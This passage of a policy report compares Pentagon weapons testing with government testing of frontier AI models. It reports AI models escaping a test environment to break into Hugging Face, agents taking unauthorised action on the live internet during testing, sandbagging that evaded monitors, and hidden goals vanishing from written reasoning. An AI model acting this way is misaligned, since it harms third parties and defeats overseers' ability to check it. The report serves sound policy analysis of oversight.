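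A weapon's own budget pays for its test, so a program manager who is short of funds has a reason to want a small one. The director can counter this by rejecting an underfunded plan. DOT&E's own spending is listed separately in the President's budget, and according to PolicyRisk's summary of section 139, the office must have enough professional staff. But the law sets no number, so a Secretary can shrink the office and maintain that the remaining staff is enough.

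DOT&E can demand the services' records and watch their tests. Its reporting to Congress is better protected than its reporting to the public. The director must produce an annual report by January 31, with an unclassified version if the full report is classified. In August 2026 members of Congress complained that the office had removed its annual reports from its public website, where readers now needed a Defense Department identity card to open them. A defense official said that adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. Defense News reports that the law requires the office to post the reports online.

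The official's concern is reasonable, because an analyst can combine many harmless facts to learn something sensitive. But the reports had been public for years, and POGO found on August 17 that the Pentagon had removed only the links, leaving the files on the website. POGO then published its own links to them. Removing the links therefore did little to keep the reports from a determined adversary, but it made them harder for ordinary readers to find.

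A bad test result causes delay and embarrassment, but any further consequence depends on the people who receive the report. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun because he agreed with DOT&E. Under current law, a Secretary who disagreed could send the same report to Congress with a rebuttal and keep buying the gun as long as Congress funded it.

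## Has independent weapons testing worked, and what has it cost?

Congress put all major weapons under DOT&E's oversight, so there is no comparable group that went without it. Judgments about the office therefore rest mostly on individual cases and auditors' general findings. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the office's civilian staff. This created something like an experiment, but the effects on weapons may take years to appear.

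### What individual cases can prove

The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun is the best-known case in DOT&E's favour. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it after DOT&E judged it ineffective. Even in this case, DOT&E's contribution is hard to judge because Weinberger already had doubts. Without DOT&E, he might have cancelled the gun anyway, or accepted the Army's view that it was good enough and bought hundreds more.

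POGO says the M16 rifle reached troops without adequate testing. The case shows the harm a missed fault can cause, but the rifle predates DOT&E, so it is not evidence of how many faults the office has prevented.

A longer list of cases would have the same weakness. The services' own test agencies run the operational tests, and they would presumably find many of the same faults if DOT&E closed. DOT&E insists on a hard enough test and gives a second opinion on the results. That changes the outcome only when the service would otherwise have chosen an easier test or interpreted the results more favorably. The list would also leave out any faults that engineers fixed early because they knew a demanding test was coming.

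There is better evidence that testing in general finds problems that program offices did not expect. In a December 2025 review of test policy, GAO wrote that weapons programs regularly start from unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. The tests then reveal unknown deficiencies, and the program costs more, takes longer or delivers less than promised. This supports testing, but it doesn't show how many of the problems were found by DOT&E rather than by the services and contractors, who also test.

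### Does testing cause the delays?

Major weapons are taking longer to reach the armed forces. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. The average rose even though the Pentagon rewrote its acquisition rules in January 2020 to emphasise speed. These averages don't show how much of the time is spent on testing.

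Program offices frequently blame late delivery on problems discovered in testing. GAO responds that testing is often just the "canary in the coal mine" for a program already in trouble. Both can be partly right. If a test in year ten exposes a fault in a design that engineers settled in year three, the developer is responsible for the fault, but a test in year four would have made it much cheaper to fix.

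One cause of delay, outdated threat forecasts, is harder to blame on either side. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study that Congress ordered from the Pentagon's outside advisers, describes how a weapon can pass its early tests and still disappoint later. Officials set requirements at the start of a program, based on a forecast of what enemies will be able to do. Engineers design to those requirements, and developmental testers check the design against them. Operational testers make their final assessment much later, sometimes years later, when the enemy may have better weapons than forecast. The board concluded that this mismatch can significantly affect a program's cost and schedule.

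An operational test against an outdated enemy would reveal little about whether the weapon is useful now, but to a contractor, testing against the current enemy looks like a change in the rules after the work is done. The board proposes assessing the enemy's capabilities and testing against them throughout development, so that the gap never gets so wide.

The board also found wasted effort. Researchers on many projects already do a lot of testing, but they do not record the results in a form that a later weapons program can easily use. When the program starts, its staff have to compile much of the information that others already have to assess the technology's risks. The board recommends that research teams hand over their data, computer models and documented assumptions together. This would save time without reducing the operational testers' role.

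Some repeat testing is worth paying for, as NASA's reliance on a single test of Hubble's mirror showed. GAO favours integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, partly because it may shrink the final operational test. How much smaller that test can safely be depends on who collected the earlier data and whether conditions were realistic.

Some delay comes from habit. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share their findings until the final report was signed. Engineers therefore lost time they could have spent fixing faults the testers already knew about. An evaluator can send a developer its raw findings the same week and still write its own conclusions, so ending this practice need not make the evaluator less independent.

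### Should testers join earlier?

GAO wants testers involved from the time a program office decides how to buy a weapon. It also wants them to test in repeated cycles, as successful companies do, and to collect users' opinions throughout. A tester who sees a draft contract can point out that a requirement is impossible to test, or that the government has forgotten to ask for the data it will need. Fixing either problem is likely to be expensive once the company has signed.

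The Pentagon has accepted this only in part. In its operational testing policy, it tells programs to involve testers in the acquisition strategy. Its developmental testing policy has similar language for software and fast-track programs, but not for the traditional route that major weapons take. GAO looked at the plans of eight current programs and found no evidence that they were following GAO's recommended practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In a letter to Hegseth, published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Donald Norcross and other members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had not addressed any of the recommendations.

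GAO's case rests partly on digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical systems. The Army's test command has digital models of its vehicle ranges. It can run far more trials on them than it could outdoors, and can simulate weather that may not occur on the day of a live test. Digital twins of weapons are still unusual. The Defense Science Board, using figures from DOT&E's fiscal year 2022 report, says only 7% of the programs DOT&E oversaw were developing one.

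GAO recommends giving government testers access to the contractor's digital twin. This would let them start before the weapon is finished, but it also brings back the problem with Hubble's mirror. If the contractor has misunderstood how a missile behaves, the missile and its digital twin may share the error, and the tester's simulations would then agree with the contractor's. Live tests can catch such an error, and the law already prevents DOT&E from relying on simulation alone for a major weapon. Testers could also build some models of their own, but they would need funding. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on weapons programs for their funding, and that programs with less money struggle to invest in digital tools.

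Joining early can also compromise testers' judgment. They may be slow to admit that requirements they helped write were wrong, and they have a reason to hope that design changes they suggested will work. Working beside the developers for years also exposes them to the peer pressure that the National Academies' committee described. The legal limit on the DOT&E director's role in developmental testing addresses only part of this problem.

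GAO's evidence does not settle how serious the risk is, because its recommended practices come from companies that develop and sell their own products. A company soon learns from its customers if its testers have been too generous. The armed forces may own a weapon for years before using it in a war, so they have more need of independent testers. A program could get most of the benefit by involving testers early in work on the requirements, contract and data, while leaving the final judgment to people who did not advise on the design. That would require more staff, but the Pentagon cut its testing staff in 2025.

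### The 2025 cuts

Hegseth ordered the reorganisation in a memo dated May 27, 2025. The memo limited DOT&E to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. The memo also ended the office's contractor support, most importantly the analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

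Hegseth explained the broader reasoning that November, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, as Military Times reported. The argument is serious because troops waiting for a new weapon must fight with an old one, and even a flawed replacement may be an improvement. The Army made a similar comparison when it defended the Sergeant York. But the Pentagon learns about a weapon's operational risk through operational tests. With fewer people to check those tests, it will have more trouble telling whether accepting more acquisition risk is reducing operational risk.

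The claimed saving is hard to trace. Hegseth put it at more than $300 million a year, and the letter from Congress said the plan cut the office's budget by almost 80%, which together imply a budget of roughly $375 million before the cut. But Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* reports that the 2026 spending bill provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the roughly $318 million the White House had requested. These figures don't show a drop close to $300 million, but they don't disprove the saving either, because officials may have prepared the request before the memo and the money covers more than DOT&E's own staff.

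In their August 2026 letter, the members of Congress asked who had calculated the saving and what analysis it was based on. A year earlier, the Pentagon had told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review. The members also asked for any studies the team had supplied.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging" and warned that it would leave the office with minimal staff. Former senior defense officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts could speed up weapons delivery but risked removing independent oversight. Hegseth's fellow Republican Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, called the decision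 "surprising" at a time when the Pentagon was starting several large projects.

One of those projects, President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defense system, may have contributed to the decision. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said DOT&E's plans to oversee its testing were at least part of the reason. Hegseth's memo gives other reasons. The office's reorganisation is also ambiguous evidence. It abolished the directorate that covered missile defense and space, but DOT&E then created a new area for space and strategic warfare and restored its staff faster than most.

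### What GAO found a year later

GAO examined the reorganisation between January and June 2026, using staffing records, documents and interviews. Its report includes a table of the office's authorised civilian positions, reproduced here with a final row added for the totals.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
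| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table understates the cut if it leaves out units that the reorganisation closed. GAO's briefing slides, which the letter from Congress cites, put the original number of positions at 126. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of them were filled. Measured by authorised positions, the cut to 30 was two-thirds from the table's starting figure, or about three-quarters from GAO's. By January 2026 cyber testing had regained almost all of its former positions, but land warfare had only about a quarter.

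The list of programs that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 to 173 in 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. POGO, which counts the programs differently, puts the drop at 251 to 152. GAO heard that some programs had finished testing, that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and that DOT&E had decided some no longer needed its oversight. The last reason is the troubling one, because an office that has just lost most of its staff may lower its standard for what needs oversight. The members of Congress asked the Pentagon how much the staff cuts had contributed to the removals, and whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop.

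Each person had more work even though the list of programs was shorter. Based on the totals in the table, the office had about three programs per civilian position before the cut, nearly six at the lowest point and just under four by January 2026. This ratio is rough because it counts some administrative positions and leaves out military staff and the lost contractors. The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, likewise told GAO that they had more programs to cover, programs in fields they did not know well, or both. Electronic warfare was one area where the office lacked expertise.

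The work stoppage at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. Action officers trying to take over a departed colleague's programs lacked the records they needed. They also lost some of their secure workspace for handling classified information.

The office lost rank as well as staff. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service, and were roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. Lower-grade action officers with no supervisory authority took over the deputy roles in addition to their existing jobs. GAO found that the senior positions had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. Deputies need that standing when they have to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate. The change in grade weakened it, although the office's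 legal powers stayed the same.

GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But action officers told GAO that losing so many people and so much expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These officers know the work well, but they had watched colleagues lose their jobs and had reason to want the positions back. GAO's counts of positions and programs are firmer evidence, but they measure how much oversight the office can do, not how well weapons work. GAO reported no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed.

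A fault was unlikely to come to light within a year. Weapons that were close to their final tests in 2025 may take several more years to reach troops in large numbers, and a fault may show up only in combat. Undocumented faults are also hard to find because DOT&E is one of the main offices that would document them. A drop in the number of faults it reports could mean that weapons have improved or that fewer people are checking.

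Researchers could eventually compare the programs that left the list with those that stayed. They could also compare the small share of fast-track programs that DOT&E oversees with the rest. Both comparisons would have to account for how DOT&E chose which programs to oversee. If the office keeps the most complex and dangerous weapons, the programs it oversees will probably have more faults than the others even if its oversight works well.

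### How Congress responded

Congress objected to the cuts but has not reversed them. The defense act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for support from federally funded research centers. But the same act reduced what the office has to approve by exempting new software programs from initial operational testing.

A month later, the negotiators of the 2026 spending bill wrote that the need to "prevent catastrophic failure" of weapons was still paramount. They directed the Pentagon to report, within two months of the bill becoming law, on how it would meet the requirements for independent testing. Their statement was not legally binding, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had not sent the report. DOT&E had itself begun to analyze its staff and workload, and its director told GAO that he was working to turn the deputy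 roles into senior supervisory positions, still below the executive level.

GAO made no formal recommendations in June 2026, but it asked whether Congress should specify the rank of the office's leaders. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would do this by requiring enough deputy directors to supervise the office, all appointed from the Senior Executive Service. The bill would also create a "repository" for testing, but this would be a directory of places where tests can happen, not the store of test data that GAO had asked about.

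The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor. When POGO reviewed both bills in mid-September, negotiators from the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text.

The committee's bill would also change who judges whether budgets for *developmental* testing are large enough. The Pentagon's research chief would review them each year, and the Secretary would have to tell Congress about any the chief did not certify as adequate. The provision does not cover operational testing. The 2025 act leaves it to the Secretary, who ordered the cuts, to ensure that DOT&E's budget request is sufficient.

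## How do government institutes test frontier AI models?

DOT&E can examine a weapon because the government is paying for it and Congress wrote the office's access into law. But private companies build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, with their own money, and they usually owe the government no access before release. The main exception is the European Union, which gained the power to demand access in August 2026.

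Government evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. The leading American models are closed, so their developers decide whether to cooperate. A developer may do so because a government can provide specialists in hacking and biology and warn it of faults before the public finds them. It may also hope that cooperating now will spare it stricter rules later.

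### One model from agreement to feedback

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Later that year US AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. The two institutes published an unusually detailed account of their methods (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

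OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards it planned for the public version. The early version had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers changed their instructions and added simple software to help it recover from errors.

The testing had five steps:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems that might hide what the model could do.
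2. They adjusted the instructions and the test environments to fix those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and worked on them again.
5. They reran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote a report.

Most of this work went into giving the model a fair chance to succeed. A model can fail a hacking task because the test is badly set up, and an evaluator who doesn't check for this could wrongly report that a dangerous model is harmless. The institutes say only that they had a "limited period" for testing. They expected users to discover techniques the institutes had not been able to try, and thought a longer evaluation would give clearer conclusions.

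They tested three areas: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, carried out the command it chose, and showed it the result. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The table compares o1 with the best of the older models on each test.

| Test | Run by | o1 | Best older model |
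|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 public challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. This rule makes sense for hacking because an attacker can keep trying. o1's average success rate on single attempts was 35%.

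The 10-point lead over the best older model is a difference of only four challenges, 18 against 14. The institutes calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of tasks. For o1, that is about 0.50 divided by √39, or 8 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the lead. But o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

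The result for o1 on UK AISI's next level of hacking tasks is unclear. The technical report lists a score of 46%, equal to that of the best older model, but US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, lists 36%.

Before the institutes published their results, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of the model's hacking attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology work. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on December 5. They published a summary on December 18, but UK AISI kept its biology findings private.

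The institutes also declined to judge whether o1 was safe or appropriate to release. They only described what the model could do and left OpenAI to decide what to do about it. DOT&E, by contrast, has to say whether a weapon is effective and suitable.

### CAISI's agreements and budget

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running in an updated form, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research.

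By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. When a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators learn little about how much it could help someone who found a way around the refusal. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce gave regular feedback. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, which the government needs if the test questions contain secrets.

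These arrangements rest on agreements, so the government can change them without passing a law. CAISI renegotiated the first two to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Secretary also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. CAISI therefore has some reason to be tactful about its findings, because it depends on companies' goodwill for access and its job includes helping them.

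CAISI also has very little money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Congress gave Pentagon testing more than 30 times as much for 2026. Weapons tests should cost more because they need ranges, vehicles and ammunition, but frontier AI testing also needs expensive computing and staff whom the developers would like to hire. By November 2026 CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research.

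### UK AISI tests by invitation

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 within its science and technology department. By May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, near the leading developers. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, which would make it roughly $80 million a year.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading AI systems before and after release and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the companies that develop these systems, national security partners and foreign governments' institutes among those who use the findings. UK AISI is not a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate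 requirements" for developers and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards.

The tests have become much harder since o1. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

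The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. Pentagon testers would not accept such conditions as a realistic operational test. UK AISI appropriately concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and it planned to add defenders to later tests.

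UK AISI also checks whether safeguards work, which is difficult when the developer keeps changing them. After the institute found a weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated them several times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A configuration problem then prevented UK AISI from confirming how effective the final version was. The institute had no power to delay the release until it could confirm this.

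Like CAISI, UK AISI receives versions of models that the public cannot buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that two of these, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an incident during a test on July 28, 2026. Testers ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. UK AISI itself disclosed the incident and has since changed the security of its tests. A developer could reasonably ask about that security before handing over a model with reduced safeguards.

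Developers can also refuse for any other reason, or for none. In September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute had no right to test it, despite three years of building expertise. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises a Financial Times account in which people familiar with the matter said the decision caused concern in the British government. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing. A government spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

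### The EU AI Office has powers in law

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers an AI model in the EU, including American companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

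These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. That changed on August 2, 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the articles of the Act that now apply:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and require access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order a developer to take corrective measures, and it can have a model taken off the market.
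- Article 101 provides for fines.

A fine can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but the delay does not affect these powers.

The AI Office began using these powers on August 24, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose the greatest risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, reports this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. No compulsory evaluation, market restriction or fine appears to have become public by early December 2026. The requests are a normal start, because a regulator needs to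 know what a company has already tested before deciding what to test itself.

The office may also lack the staff to do much more. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than the civilian positions left at DOT&E after the 2025 cuts and partial recovery. The new rules nonetheless made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026). The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing and opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on others' models, and tips from whistleblowers.

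Those channels could help regulators learn of incidents, since the right to demand information is of limited use to a regulator that does not know what to ask about. This problem became obvious in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

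### Classified tests under the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump created another route for testing in the United States with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order concerns one kind of danger, the ability of AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the process. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role.

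The three agencies have to develop classified benchmarks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then determines which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing will qualify
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
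- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to the partners, which may come well before a public one. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he was concerned it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The final order explicitly states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or approval before a developer releases a model.

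Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government had finished the framework by early August. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore could not see what participating developers had agreed to, or what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish. The Brennan Center reads the order as apparently allowing a developer to release the model in that case.

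Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could guide attackers, and developers could tune their models to stay just below a known threshold. NIST also hides its test data, but it publishes its methods, so outsiders can check them for mistakes. They can't do this with a classified benchmark, because its method is secret too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch an error.

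The three agencies are also unevenly prepared. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury knows about the threats to banks but not about AI more generally. That leaves the NSA with most of the relevant expertise as well as the final decision.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

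On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its export-control powers over sensitive technology to take two models off the market. It told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public.

Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although no law created one.

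No published evaluation led to the order. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The agencies had not had time to set up their classified tests. The warning may have been correct, and an official who believed it might reasonably have acted before the tests were ready. But the company was a rival with an obvious interest in giving the warning, and no independent evaluator had publicly confirmed it.

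Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies denied that the dispute was connected to the export order. Without published test results or a published standard, outsiders have little evidence to judge that denial.

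The order probably gives developers more reason to cooperate with the government early, since they might lose a product for weeks. It may also make them more careful about what they show in voluntary tests to CAISI, which belongs to the same department as the bureau that issued the order.

### How the three systems compare

The table applies the five questions from the start of this report to the American, British and European arrangements.

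| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer agrees to work with CAISI; Trump's order assigns hacking benchmarks to the Treasury, NSA and CISA | The developer decides whether to admit UK AISI | The AI Act names the AI Office |
| Who pays it? | The government; CAISI gets $10 million a year | The government; about eight times as much | The EU |
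| What may it see? | Whatever the developer agrees to supply, often with safeguards reduced | Whatever the developer agrees to supply, including versions not on sale | Documents, information and the model itself, on demand |
| Who controls publication? | The government; the hacking benchmarks are classified | UK AISI, which has withheld some findings | The Commission |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing fixed, though the government has used export controls against a developer | Advice to the developer, and warnings to others in government | Corrective measures, removal from the market or a fine |

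All three systems do well on payment, since no developer pays its evaluator the way factories in Gujarat did. Access is the weakest point of the American and British systems. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can withhold its model from testing, and unlike a seller of face recognition software, it doesn't have many buyers who insist on a government test.

The EU has solved that problem in law by making access compulsory, but it has far less testing experience than UK AISI, which had been examining unreleased models for more than two years before the EU's powers took effect. Compulsory access may also be less useful than it seems. The o1 testers needed several rounds of adjustments to get a fair result, even though the developer was cooperating. A developer that supplies a model only because the law requires it could comply fully without telling evaluators about the model's quirks.

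## How much must an evaluator be able to see?

The EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model, but access can mean anything from a login to a desk in the developer's offices. With only a login, an evaluator can give the model tasks and read its answers, but can't see how the developer trained it or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved inside the company.

### Levels of access

The table lists levels of access, from what any customer can see to what the developer's staff can see. Each question is one that an evaluator cannot reliably answer with only the levels above it.

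| What the evaluator gets | A question that requires it |
|---|---|
| The public product | Does the system treat customers as the developer says it does? |
| A pre-release model | Does the model have a dangerous ability that the developer should deal with before release? |
| A version without safeguards | How much could the model help someone who got around its refusals? |
| The model's written reasoning | Did the model break a rule by mistake or deliberately? |
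| The model's weights | Does the activity inside the model match the reasons it writes down? |
| Training records | Did training reward the model for cheating? |
| Staff and internal systems | Would the company notice if its own AI agents misbehaved? |

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while it works through a problem. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. An evaluator with the weights can measure activity inside the model and retrain it. Training records include the tasks the model was trained on, the rewards it received, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

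Evaluators don't always gain these levels of access in order. CAISI could download the weights of DeepSeek's model, for example, but could not learn from them how DeepSeek used the model internally.

In 2024, Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that testing a model only from outside is not enough for many rigorous audits. Adan and colleagues use that argument to explain how an evaluator can design every test and still be unable to examine many properties that matter for safety. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that most third-party evaluators still test models through an external interface. Casper also co-wrote this paper, so it is not independent support for the 2024 argument, but it draws on cases from after 2024.

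### How more access changes findings

Access to a model's written reasoning makes its misbehaviour easier to catch. Charnock and colleagues cite a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which monitors' average catch rate was 52% without the reasoning and 80% with it. Someone who sees only a model's actions may be unable to tell a clumsy mistake from sabotage.

A model's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence as models improve. OpenAI's Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 did, and it can do more without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. Evaluators who read a model's reasoning therefore also need a way to check whether it can be trusted.

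Training records can help an evaluator find errors in how a model was trained. Anthropic has reported that, because of a technical error, it partly based rewards on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that pleases whoever scores it. An outsider with only the finished model would have had little chance of discovering the error, and the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to report it.

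Some problems may also become invisible before a model is finished. Charnock and colleagues describe evidence that a model's tendency to pursue a hidden goal can increase during training and then stop showing in its reasoning. Tests of the final version could miss this tendency, but earlier checkpoints might reveal it and the training data might show its cause.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks arise inside the company, often long before release. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so a test just before the public launch may come too late. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would gain from deeper access, but the July break-in at Hugging Face supports its argument because the OpenAI models responsible were still in internal testing.

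### Short tests and models that recognise them

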